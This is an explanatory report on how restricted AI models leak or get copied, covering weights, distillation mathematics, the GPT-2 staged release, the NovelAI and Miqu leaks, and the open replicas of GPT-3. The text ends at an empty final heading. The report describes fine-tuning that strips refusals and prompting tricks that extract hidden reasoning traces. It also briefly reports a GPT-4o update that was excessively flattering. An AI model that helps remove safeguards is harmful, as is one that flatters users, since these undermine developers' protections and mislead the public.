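# Leaked and imitated AI models: historical cases and their effects on safety and competition

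## How restricted AI models leak and get copied

A leaked AI model is one whose files, code or access have spread beyond the people its developer authorised. An imitated or copied model is one that outsiders have rebuilt from what the developer published or from the original's answers. Leaks and copying mostly affect restricted models, which a developer typically keeps on its own computers while letting others send requests. The restriction protects the developer's income and serves as a safety measure, so its failure affects competitors, customers and anyone whom a misused model could harm.

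### Weights, access and fine-tuning

The most valuable thing that can leak is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Training adjusts these numbers over a vast number of examples until the model's replies are good. Software then uses them to compute a reply to each prompt. In a 2024 report on open models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that other components also matter, including the training data and the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights.

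A model's weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

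A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights, so others can only send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though the licence may limit what they can do with them. Closed models vary in how much access they allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, gives Midjourney v7 as an example of a closed model that people could reach only through its maker's own application. Claude 4 also took requests from other companies' software through an application programming interface (API), and customers could adapt GPT-5 to their own needs without receiving its weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 were open-weight. People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

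Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch, and it lets a hospital or law firm adapt a general model to its own documents. It can also remove a model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In their view, enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and defenders can at best make the process laborious.

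Some of a model's safeguards are learned in training and stored in its weights, such as refusing certain requests. Others run on the developer's servers, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse and checks on who holds an account. Someone who downloads or steals the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without the other safeguards.

Developers restrict models to preserve the safeguards meant to limit misuse and to protect revenue. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model wants to charge for each request, and cannot do so for long if a rival can serve the same model. RAND treats the commercial motive as the older of the two and public safety as an additional motive that grows as models become more capable. The same restrictions serve both purposes, so an outsider can rarely tell which weighed more. A typical example is OpenAI's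 statement of October 2023, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The statement was written ahead of a government summit on AI safety, but it also calls the weights "proprietary" and says OpenAI shares them only with its partner Microsoft.

Restricting a model tends to achieve less the sooner people can get an equally good one without breaking the restriction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A later analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber abilities and found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On those figures, a leak of a leading model makes its abilities available some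 months before open releases probably would have. Those months may still matter a good deal if the abilities are dangerous and defenders need the time.

### Four ways a restriction fails

Restriction fails most completely when a model's weights leak, as happened to Meta's research model LLaMA in 2023. Whoever has the weights has the full-strength model and needs no further research to use it. They don't get the training data, training code or team needed to make the next model, or any later updates and fixes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief, unlike the developer, has no reputation or legal standing to protect, and so has less reason to restore any safeguards.

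Code and know-how can leak even when a model's weights do not. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, compares the two kinds of loss. Stolen weights can be used immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But that person can then apply it to every later model as well. Methods are also harder to guard, because weights can be kept on a few secure servers, whereas methods are recorded in code and documents and known to staff. Some of the most important methods are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation.

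Access to a model can also leak. An outsider may get hold of an authorised user's login, or buy access from a proxy service, a reseller that passes requests to a model its customers are not permitted to use directly. This is the weakest form of leak. The outsider gets past the account checks and can use the model, but has no file to keep or alter, and the developer's filters still apply.

Replication means building a comparable model from published descriptions, without the original's weights or outputs. The replicator owns the resulting model outright and doesn't depend on anyone else's servers, but it must find its own data, pay for its own training run and work out whatever the publication left out. Any safeguards are up to the replicator. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published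 GPT-3, a language model, in May 2020. Meta completed an explicit replication and released an equally good model 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Secrecy about methods slows replication but doesn't prevent it, because a product on sale itself reveals some information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer.

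In distillation, the copier trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher belongs to another developer, the result is an imitation model. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities, mainly those the copier's questions drew out, but the copier does not get the teacher's weights. Distillation saves much of the labour of writing training examples, but the copier still needs computing power and a student model to start from, which can be an open-weight model. The teacher's filters and monitoring remain on its developer's servers and are not copied.

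Distilling a model and stealing its weights overlap slightly, because API requests can also expose some weights. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, cites work from 2024 in which researchers used carefully designed API requests to recover one component of production language models, the projection layers. This falls far short of recovering a whole model, and distillation does not require it.

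### Distillation step by step

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets the procedure out formally, and it is short:

1. The copier assembles a list of prompts covering the abilities it wants.
2. It sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the answer.
3. It fine-tunes the student on the stored pairs of prompt and answer.

All the learning happens in the third step. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Call the prompt *x* and the teacher's answer *y*, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ. Let p be the probability the student assigns. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

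loss = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

The loss is the negative log-probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. It is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Each token's term is conditioned on the teacher's earlier tokens, so the third token still provides useful training even if the student would have gotten the second one wrong.

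Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed this objective for machine translation, as an approximation to something more demanding. The older method comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to squeeze a large, slow model into a small one that was cheap to run. They trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. With q(k) for the teacher's probability of option k and p(k) for the student's, the loss at each prediction is:

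loss = −Σₖ q(k) log p(k)

The probabilities of the wrong answers turn out to be informative. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a model that recognises pictures may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than its chance of being a carrot. A student that learns these ratios learns which things resemble each other. To make small probabilities count for more, Hinton and colleagues flatten them with a "temperature" T. If zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for option i, then

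qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" used handwritten digits to test how much a smaller network can learn from a larger one's outputs. The large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another run, the images used for the transfer included no 3s. After one correction for its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

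An invented example shows the difference between the two objectives. Suppose the prompt is "Tomorrow it will probably", only three words can follow, and the teacher happens to output "rain". Training changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's current probability.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the answer "rain" alone | Push from the teacher's full probabilities |
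|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| snow | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| hail | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

With the text alone, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Training pushes "rain" up and the other two words down equally. The loss would reach zero only if the student gave "rain" a probability of 1, whereas the teacher gives it 0.7. With the full probabilities, the loss is 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.39, or about 0.90. Its minimum is about 0.80, reached when the student's three probabilities equal the teacher's. The first training step already pushes "hail" down three times as hard as "snow".

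A copier who sees only text can compensate by repeating the request. If ten requests return "rain" seven times, "snow" twice and "hail" once, the average of the ten pushes exactly matches the last column of the table. This is one reason unauthorised distillation tends to involve many requests.

People who copy a closed model mostly have to train on its text, because the service withholds the probabilities behind each word. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build a language model for statistics, trained its student on text from a teacher model's API and cites needing only that text as the method's practical advantage. Lacking the probabilities may matter less than theory suggests. Kim and Rush found that training on the teacher's text worked better than matching its word-by-word probabilities for English to German translation, and about as well for Thai to English. But they ran their own teacher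 and could search for its highest-scoring translation of each sentence, while a customer of a closed service gets only the answer it returns.

### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models to get versions that are cheaper to serve or small enough for a phone. This differs from copying because it is done with permission. The *Issue Brief* (February 2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it takes place inside one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. The distiller may then be able to use the teacher's probabilities and even its internal activations. What the forum calls "adversarial" distillation often relies on covert or indirect access, provides only the teacher's outputs, and in many cases breaks the developer's terms of use. Anthropic has accused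 other companies of running campaigns of this kind against its Claude models.

The forum is most concerned about reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. A trace shows the student model how to reach a result as well as the result itself. Companies usually hide the full trace, but the brief describes several ways around this. A copier may ask for step-by-step working, give the model a draft chain of reasoning to correct, or have it grade other answers and explain its marking in detail. Copying is hard to detect because ordinary customers might also do any of these things, as the brief acknowledges.

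The forum argues that a student model can pick up a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This is true of filters and monitoring, but less certain for learned refusals, because whether the student picks those up depends on which answers the copier collects and what further training the student receives. The brief includes no measurements of this, and it comes from companies that lose business to imitators. It also calls all distillers "malicious actors". "Unauthorised" would be more accurate, because distillers include both start-ups that break a contract to build a cheaper chatbot and groups that want help with cyberattacks, and only the latter intend harm.

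### Why only access can be withdrawn

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The developer of a closed model can also close an abusive customer's account, but it cannot even see what someone does with a downloaded copy of an open one.

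Leaked weights are as hard to withdraw as openly released ones. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real obstacle for casual users. But removal doesn't affect copies already on private disks, or those passing directly between users over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. Large models are slightly easier for a developer to control after a leak. NTIA points out that the largest and most heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal demands, while a small model can run unnoticed at home.

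A developer can interrupt distillation by cutting off the copier's access, which stops the supply of new answers at least until the copier finds another account or a reseller. But the developer can't recall the answers the copier has already stored, or any student model the copier has trained on them.

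## GPT-2: a staged release overtaken by replication, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. At the time, AI researchers, including those at OpenAI, usually put a model online with the paper describing it. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. Some of the poor ones described fires burning under water.

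OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, training data and training code, and released a technical paper and a version less than a tenth the size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with abusive or fake posts, or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It also acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It aimed to keep that group small at first and give the field time to discuss the issue.

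Some of OpenAI's staff were thinking beyond GPT-2. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's interview-based history of the episode, quotes an employee who thought the field had to practise withholding models before doing so became important. The employee also recalled seeing Google researchers write in January about generating long, realistic articles. OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before Google did.

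### Four sizes in nine months

In May OpenAI called the approach "staged release", meaning that it would publish a family of models gradually, from the smallest to the largest. It intended to see how people used each size before deciding about the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) sets out the full sequence.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons |
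|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Far less capable than the full model, but enough for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Substantially less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something like it |
| 20 August | 774 million | Minimal evidence of misuse, good uses of the smaller sizes, and early results from research partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, text only slightly more convincing than the previous size's, and a wish to complete the experiment |

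OpenAI also shared the larger sizes early with selected outsiders, under contracts that barred them from passing the model on. It named Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin as partners.

In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, though one was publicly released two days later.

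### Two replications, one published

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had never worked with this type of model before. By his account in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the work took about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google supplied about a week on a large cluster of its AI chips through a programme that gives researchers free computing. Leahy told Shevlane that this computing was worth around $43,000.

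OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called Leahy within a day and described how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy took this seriously but still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after a second call, with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Shlegeris told him that releasing GPT-2 itself would probably do little direct harm. He argued that it mattered more whether AI researchers got used to letting each other be cautious before far more powerful systems arrived. Leahy agreed at once. He told Shevlane that the field's default was to publish everything or face ridicule, and that he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break a better norm.

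His model also turned out to be much worse than he had thought. The usual measure is perplexity, where a score of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In his *Addendum*, Leahy reported a perplexity of 43.79 on a set of Wikipedia text, against 18.67 for GPT-2. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, his model scored 109.47 and GPT-2 scored 8.63. He doubted that his model wrote better than the smallest official one. He still held it back, because he thought the faults were easy to fix and someone could use it to build a stronger model more quickly. After OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, he published his own model, which he labelled "inferior" in project notes reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms.

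Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, made the opposite decision and put a 1.5-billion-parameter model online on 22 August for anyone to download. They started from the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers in Seattle had built that spring to study fake news, and recreated OpenAI's training data by collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model's perplexity scores were generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's and better than those of the 774-million-parameter version, so it was a real substitute, unlike Leahy's model.

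Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing in *OpenGPT-2*. According to Shevlane's interviews, the students used about $500,000 worth of Google's free computing on ten versions, the first of which proved the best. In the same interviews, Gokaslan estimated that a patient person could train a version for under $10,000 by accepting more than a month of training.

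The students gave two reasons for publishing. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if replication was hard, and that since two students with no background in language modelling had just managed it, a great many other people could too. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so a public copy would help defenders. The first argument is persuasive about well-connected students but weaker about spammers. A friend at the university had introduced the students to the head of Google's free computing programme, and a spammer would have had no such contact.

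Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted papers showing what its chips could do, which gave it a reason to support the students. Gokaslan also said that the company asked them to release the model quietly to avoid bad press. The OpenGPT-2 post thanks Google and says that the company's support did not imply endorsement.

### What researchers measured during the delay

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, a person picked the better outputs, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% of readers judged the machine-written articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

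Their follow-up removed the human editor. The researchers gave each of the three larger models the first sentence of a *New York Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, generated 300 stories per model, and used a program to remove stray advertisements. About 200 people per model, recruited online, then read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited this as a reason to go ahead with the final release. Readers often noticed mistakes and explained them away, although one objected to a story that mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. The study covers a single news topic and measures whether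 people find a text credible, not whether it changes their views.

Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. OpenAI first tried a simple program that counted words and word pairs. On a test where guessing would score 50%, it distinguished the smallest model's output from real text with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with 74%. OpenAI then fine-tuned another company's language model into a better detector, which was about 95% accurate on the largest model's output.

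OpenAI considered that too low to rely on. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the fakes but also flag 49,500 genuine posts, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning made detection harder, and accuracy in one test fell to 76% after OpenAI adapted GPT-2 to Amazon reviews.

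The most direct study of misuse came from Middlebury's centre on terrorism. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on four collections of texts: white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. They prompted each version to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, fed the last sentence of each answer back in to get more, and collected about 50 long outputs per version. Keyword counts and automatic sorting by topic both separated the four ideologies fairly cleanly. Some outputs strayed, however. The white supremacist version, for example, produced several lines calling for the destruction of Christianity before returning to white supremacist themes. Grover's detector missed most of the fine-tuned text but almost never flagged human writing. The researchers found the low rate of false flags somewhat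 reassuring, since even a few flags on one account's posts would be good grounds for suspicion. They showed that an extremist group could produce propaganda in its own style, but had not yet tested whether it would persuade anyone.

OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. It found talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who didn't understand the technology, but no working code. Solaiman and colleagues noted that this method would miss criminal groups and governments with the skill to work in private.

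### Whether the delay was worth it

The delay gave OpenAI evidence before it released the largest model, though the company could probably have had much more. It had only four partner groups, and an OpenAI employee told Shevlane that as late as April 2019 a colleague had warned that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, said that OpenAI offered his team only limited access, so they built their own model. He thought that keeping models from researchers was the greater danger, because defenders would have nothing ready when an adversary trained one. Shevlane doubts that studying a dangerous tool always yields a defence against it. For example, a detector helps only if websites pay to run it and users tolerate it. But he agrees that the limited access weakened the policy, because it pushed people like Zellers and the Brown students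 into replicating GPT-2.

Many researchers thought the staged release pointless because they expected quick replication. It took just over six months, and came about eleven weeks before OpenAI's final release. Salesforce followed in September with a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was easier to steer, and Zellers released the largest Grover the same month. Shevlane calls the result a partial success and estimates that OpenAI kept an equivalent model from malicious users for four to seven months. In hindsight, the delay protected the public from rather little. It mostly hindered people with limited skill and money, as Solaiman and colleagues expected, and OpenAI saw no such people doing anything serious with the smaller versions. OpenAI could not have known that in February. Clark later conceded something similar in an essay quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), comparing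 forecasting AI risks to having the right idea about a market but getting the timing wrong.

Others suspected a publicity stunt. Some complained that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. One joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a Wikipedia benchmark by 0.8 points. Shevlane answers that a powerful new ability both earns credit and creates risk, so any laboratory that warns about its own work will appear to be boasting. That seems right, and it makes the suspicion hard to confirm or refute. The publicity did have drawbacks, whatever OpenAI's motive. Solaiman and colleagues blamed media attention for the early talk of misuse, and Leahy said that OpenAI's air of mystery was part of what made GPT-2 worth copying.

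The staged release changed publishing norms more at companies than at universities, where departments mostly cannot tell researchers what to publish. Hugging Face, which had trained its own version, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also held back, although it thought OpenAI overestimated the danger. NVIDIA published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model without the weights, a decision an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad press.

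Staged release remained one option among several. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not have to worry about losing their place over an unflattering finding. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described a staged release interrupted by a leak. Stability AI had planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Early access for chosen users was still in use in 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected organisations first.

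### GPT-3 and its open replicas

OpenAI did not use a staged release for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. From June 2020, it offered the model only through an API, and gave the revenue from charging for access as one of its reasons. OpenAI set no schedule for releasing the weights, so outsiders who wanted an open version had to build one.

Leahy was among the first to try. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord to replicate GPT-3 in public. They assembled a large training dataset, the Pile, then released the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Stella Biderman, who later led the group, told the US Senate in a written statement that three of its models had each been the world's largest open-source language model when released.

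This was partly a reversal for Leahy, the student who had withheld his GPT-2. In a post explaining why it would release a large model, EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of any damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that simply building a bigger model worked. EleutherAI expected well-funded groups to have their own models soon, and called putting a model behind a paid API "security theatre". It also argued that researchers needed the weights to understand how such models work, including how they might become dangerous. The group added that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, since nobody could know what it might do. This limit is consistent with Leahy's position in 2019, when he had cared more about caution towards future systems than about GPT-2 itself.

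The 99% figure is a guess, and EleutherAI's own record counts against part of the argument. The group wrote that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could, but its largest model of the period had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Meta released a full-size replica, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Meta let anyone download the smaller versions and gave the largest to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. GPT-3 was expensive to build, so a full-size replica took much longer to appear than GPT-2's had.

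The best-known misuse of an open replica came a month later. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J on several years of posts from a board notorious for racism and abuse on the anonymous forum 4chan. He called the model GPT-4chan and used it to run bots on the same board, where they posted about 15,000 messages in a day without telling users they were bots. He also put the model on Hugging Face, which blocked downloads after people had taken copies. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning the deployment. Kilcher defended it as a prank and disputed that it had harmed anyone.

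Kilcher did for real roughly what the Middlebury researchers had done as a test in 2019, and he needed nobody's permission because the weights were open. The harm is harder to judge because the bots added offensive posts to a board that was already full of them, but the same method would work on a forum where such posts would do more harm.

### What a GPT-2 costs now

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, maintains nanochat, an open-source project for training a small chatbot from scratch. In January 2026 he compared its training costs with GPT-2's, in a note that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI's training run in 2019 used 32 Google chips for seven days at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. Karpathy could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after just over three hours of training on a single machine with eight NVIDIA chips, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years,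 or about 2.5-fold a year. The tests do not measure how convincing a fake news story is, so they relate only loosely to the dangers OpenAI had in mind. By March 2026 contributors to nanochat had cut the time to about two hours, which costs roughly $48 at the same hourly rate.

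## NovelAI and Miqu: two commercial models that leaked

OpenAI said it held back GPT-2 for safety reasons, whereas NovelAI and Mistral, two young companies, restricted models that they wanted to sell. In October 2022, the model behind NovelAI's new image service leaked three days after the service launched. An early Mistral language model leaked in January 2024. Both companies had started from weights that another developer had already released, so the leaks mainly exposed what each company had added.

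### NovelAI's first week

NovelAI is a subscription service that launched in 2021 to help people write stories. On 3 October 2022 its owner, the American company Anlatan, added an anime image generator. The company had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures from Danbooru, a site where users repost and label anime art. According to Nieman Lab, demand was so heavy that NovelAI had to pause the service for emergency maintenance. Artists were angry because many of Danbooru's pictures are reposts of their work. Danbooru said it had no connection with NovelAI and did not condone what it was doing.

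NovelAI described its improvements to Stable Diffusion in a blog post. Stable Diffusion had been trained on square crops, so it often drew people without heads or feet. NovelAI sorted its training pictures by shape and trained on one shape at a time, so it cropped very little. It also tripled the maximum prompt length to 225 tokens. Another change helped the model apply colours to the right things. When asked for the character Hatsune Miku in a red dress, earlier versions tended to make her hair and eyes red too.

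On 6 October intruders broke into the company's private code repositories and took its software and image models. The files spread as a torrent. Analytics India Magazine noted that anyone could now make the images NovelAI had reserved for paying users. On 10 October a Chinese-language guide, novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), recorded that the latest software for running such models at home would work on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. By 19 October download links were going dead, and the guide asked readers to help share backups.

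### Merging models by averaging their weights

Hobbyists soon began merging the leaked model with others, which means combining the weights of two models without further training. The simplest method averages each weight with its counterpart. If a weight is 0.2 in the leaked anime model and 0.6 in a model fine-tuned on oil paintings, an equal merge sets it to 0.4. A merge that is three parts anime to one part painting sets it to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. A program does this for every weight in minutes on a home computer. The merged model tends to draw in a style between the two.

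Averaging the two models works because both started as Stable Diffusion and fine-tuning changed each one's weights only slightly, so a weight in a given position has much the same function in both. Averaging two models trained separately from scratch usually produces nonsense.

Hobbyists can also transfer only the change that fine-tuning made. If the example weight was 0.3 in the original Stable Diffusion, the anime training lowered it by 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from the painting model's 0.6 gives 0.5, which adds some of the anime training while keeping all of the painting training.

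Merging also makes a model's ancestry hard to prove, because a merged file need not share a single number with the leaked one. Many users believe that Anything V3, a popular anime model from late 2022, contains NovelAI's leaked weights. In a discussion on its Hugging Face page, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), one user said that the publisher had confessed, and quoted two takedown notices that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November 2022. Others dismissed the posts as spam. The common belief may well be right, but the quoted notices are not evidence for it, because they concern online notebooks that were distributing NovelAI's own files and don't mention Anything V3. Another user asked whether NovelAI had itself committed piracy by training on artists' work.

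### The dispute over AUTOMATIC1111

Many people ran Stable Diffusion at home through a free interface by a developer who used the name AUTOMATIC1111. Shortly after the leak, he added support for hypernetworks, small networks that steer a large model towards a subject or style without changing its weights. NovelAI used hypernetworks, so the interface now worked with more of the leaked material. On 11 October, the interface also gained a setting that brought its pictures closer to those of NovelAI's official service.

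Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, accused the developer AUTOMATIC1111 of using stolen code. According to novelai.dev, AUTOMATIC1111 replied that his code came from older, open research, that the disputed function had been public since December 2021, and that NovelAI had copied from him. Moderators of the Stable Diffusion community on Discord asked him to remove hypernetwork support. They said a core NovelAI developer thought the code must be connected to the leak. They banned him after he refused.

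Mostaque defended the ban in a question-and-answer session that October, transcribed in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. He acknowledged that NovelAI had copied some code, but said it had withdrawn the code and apologised as soon as someone pointed this out, whereas AUTOMATIC1111 had not. He also relied on private messages that he did not publish. Analytics India Magazine took AUTOMATIC1111's side, arguing that his code came out before NovelAI's.

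None of these accounts compares the two programs line by line, so they cannot establish who copied what. The timing suggests that the leak prompted AUTOMATIC1111 to add the feature, but he could have done that without copying any code. NovelAI's blog post, published within days of the breach, then outlined how its hypernetworks worked. The ban had little practical effect on the leaked models because Stability AI did not try to have the interface removed from GitHub, which hosted its code.

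### What NovelAI lost

Mostaque said that NovelAI had been about to make its improvements open-source anyway, he believed within a week. If so, losing the code did the company little harm, and the models were the more serious loss. Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, kept trying to have both removed. In a takedown notice published by GitHub (2022) at the end of November, it reported a repository that linked to the leaked models and included a copy of its server software. Anlatan also listed 23 further copies by other users, and said this was the second time it had caught the person responsible for the repository.

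The business grew despite the leak. In March 2023 Anlatan was among the first customers of the cloud company CoreWeave to use NVIDIA's new H100 chips. NovelAI (2024) reported that it was producing about 4.8 million images a day. The company presumably lost some subscribers to the free copies, but it has not published an estimate. Subscribers needed no graphics card and got each new model as it came out, while the leaked files included only the version from October 2022.

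NovelAI eventually published its first generation of image models itself, less than two years after they leaked. It offers the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use, under two licences that apply together, one of which forbids commercial use. The download page was up by September 2024, when a Hugging Face user suggested small corrections to it (TheFresh, 2024, *Update README.md*). NovelAI has also released its second anime model and, according to its *Image Generation Models*, an early model for drawing animal characters.

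### Miqu: an anonymous upload

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" put a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* describes how users worked out where it came from. The download page listed the same prompt format as Mistral's models, meaning the layout in which a model expects requests. Mistral, a Paris start-up, was known for releasing models without announcement, so some people suspected it had leaked this one itself. Others guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized".

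Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer digits, which lets the model fit on cheaper hardware but slightly lowers its quality. A model with 70 billion weights normally takes up about 140 gigabytes. miqudev's upload, *miqu-1-70b*, contained three quantised versions of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. One user reported that Miqu answered shorter requests in under a minute on a server rented for $30 a month.

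The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, on most of the tests users ran. It beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model that the company sold, on some tests and came second only to GPT-4 on one. These were quick tests by enthusiasts in the first few days, so they are weak evidence that Miqu was close to GPT-4 in general.

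Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said Mistral had made the model in a hurry for a few selected customers by retraining Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and had finished the main training on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B (27 September 2023). Miqu was about four months old when it leaked. Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file, but he did not say whether it had helped identify the employee.

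A year earlier, Meta had responded to the leak of its LLaMA model with takedown requests. Mensch instead proposed an edit to Miqu's download page, commenting that the uploader "might consider attribution". The files were still on the page ten months later.

Most replies to his edit, in the Hugging Face thread *Might consider attribution*, were enthusiastic. Many commenters asked him to publish the full-precision weights too, and one proposed a licence called "apache-2.0-but-leaked". One user objected that the model was stolen, that Mistral might have had good reasons for not releasing it, and that an early version could have serious faults nobody had found. The safety concern was fair, because a developer may give a few known customers a model it has not yet tested for public release.

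### What people built from Miqu

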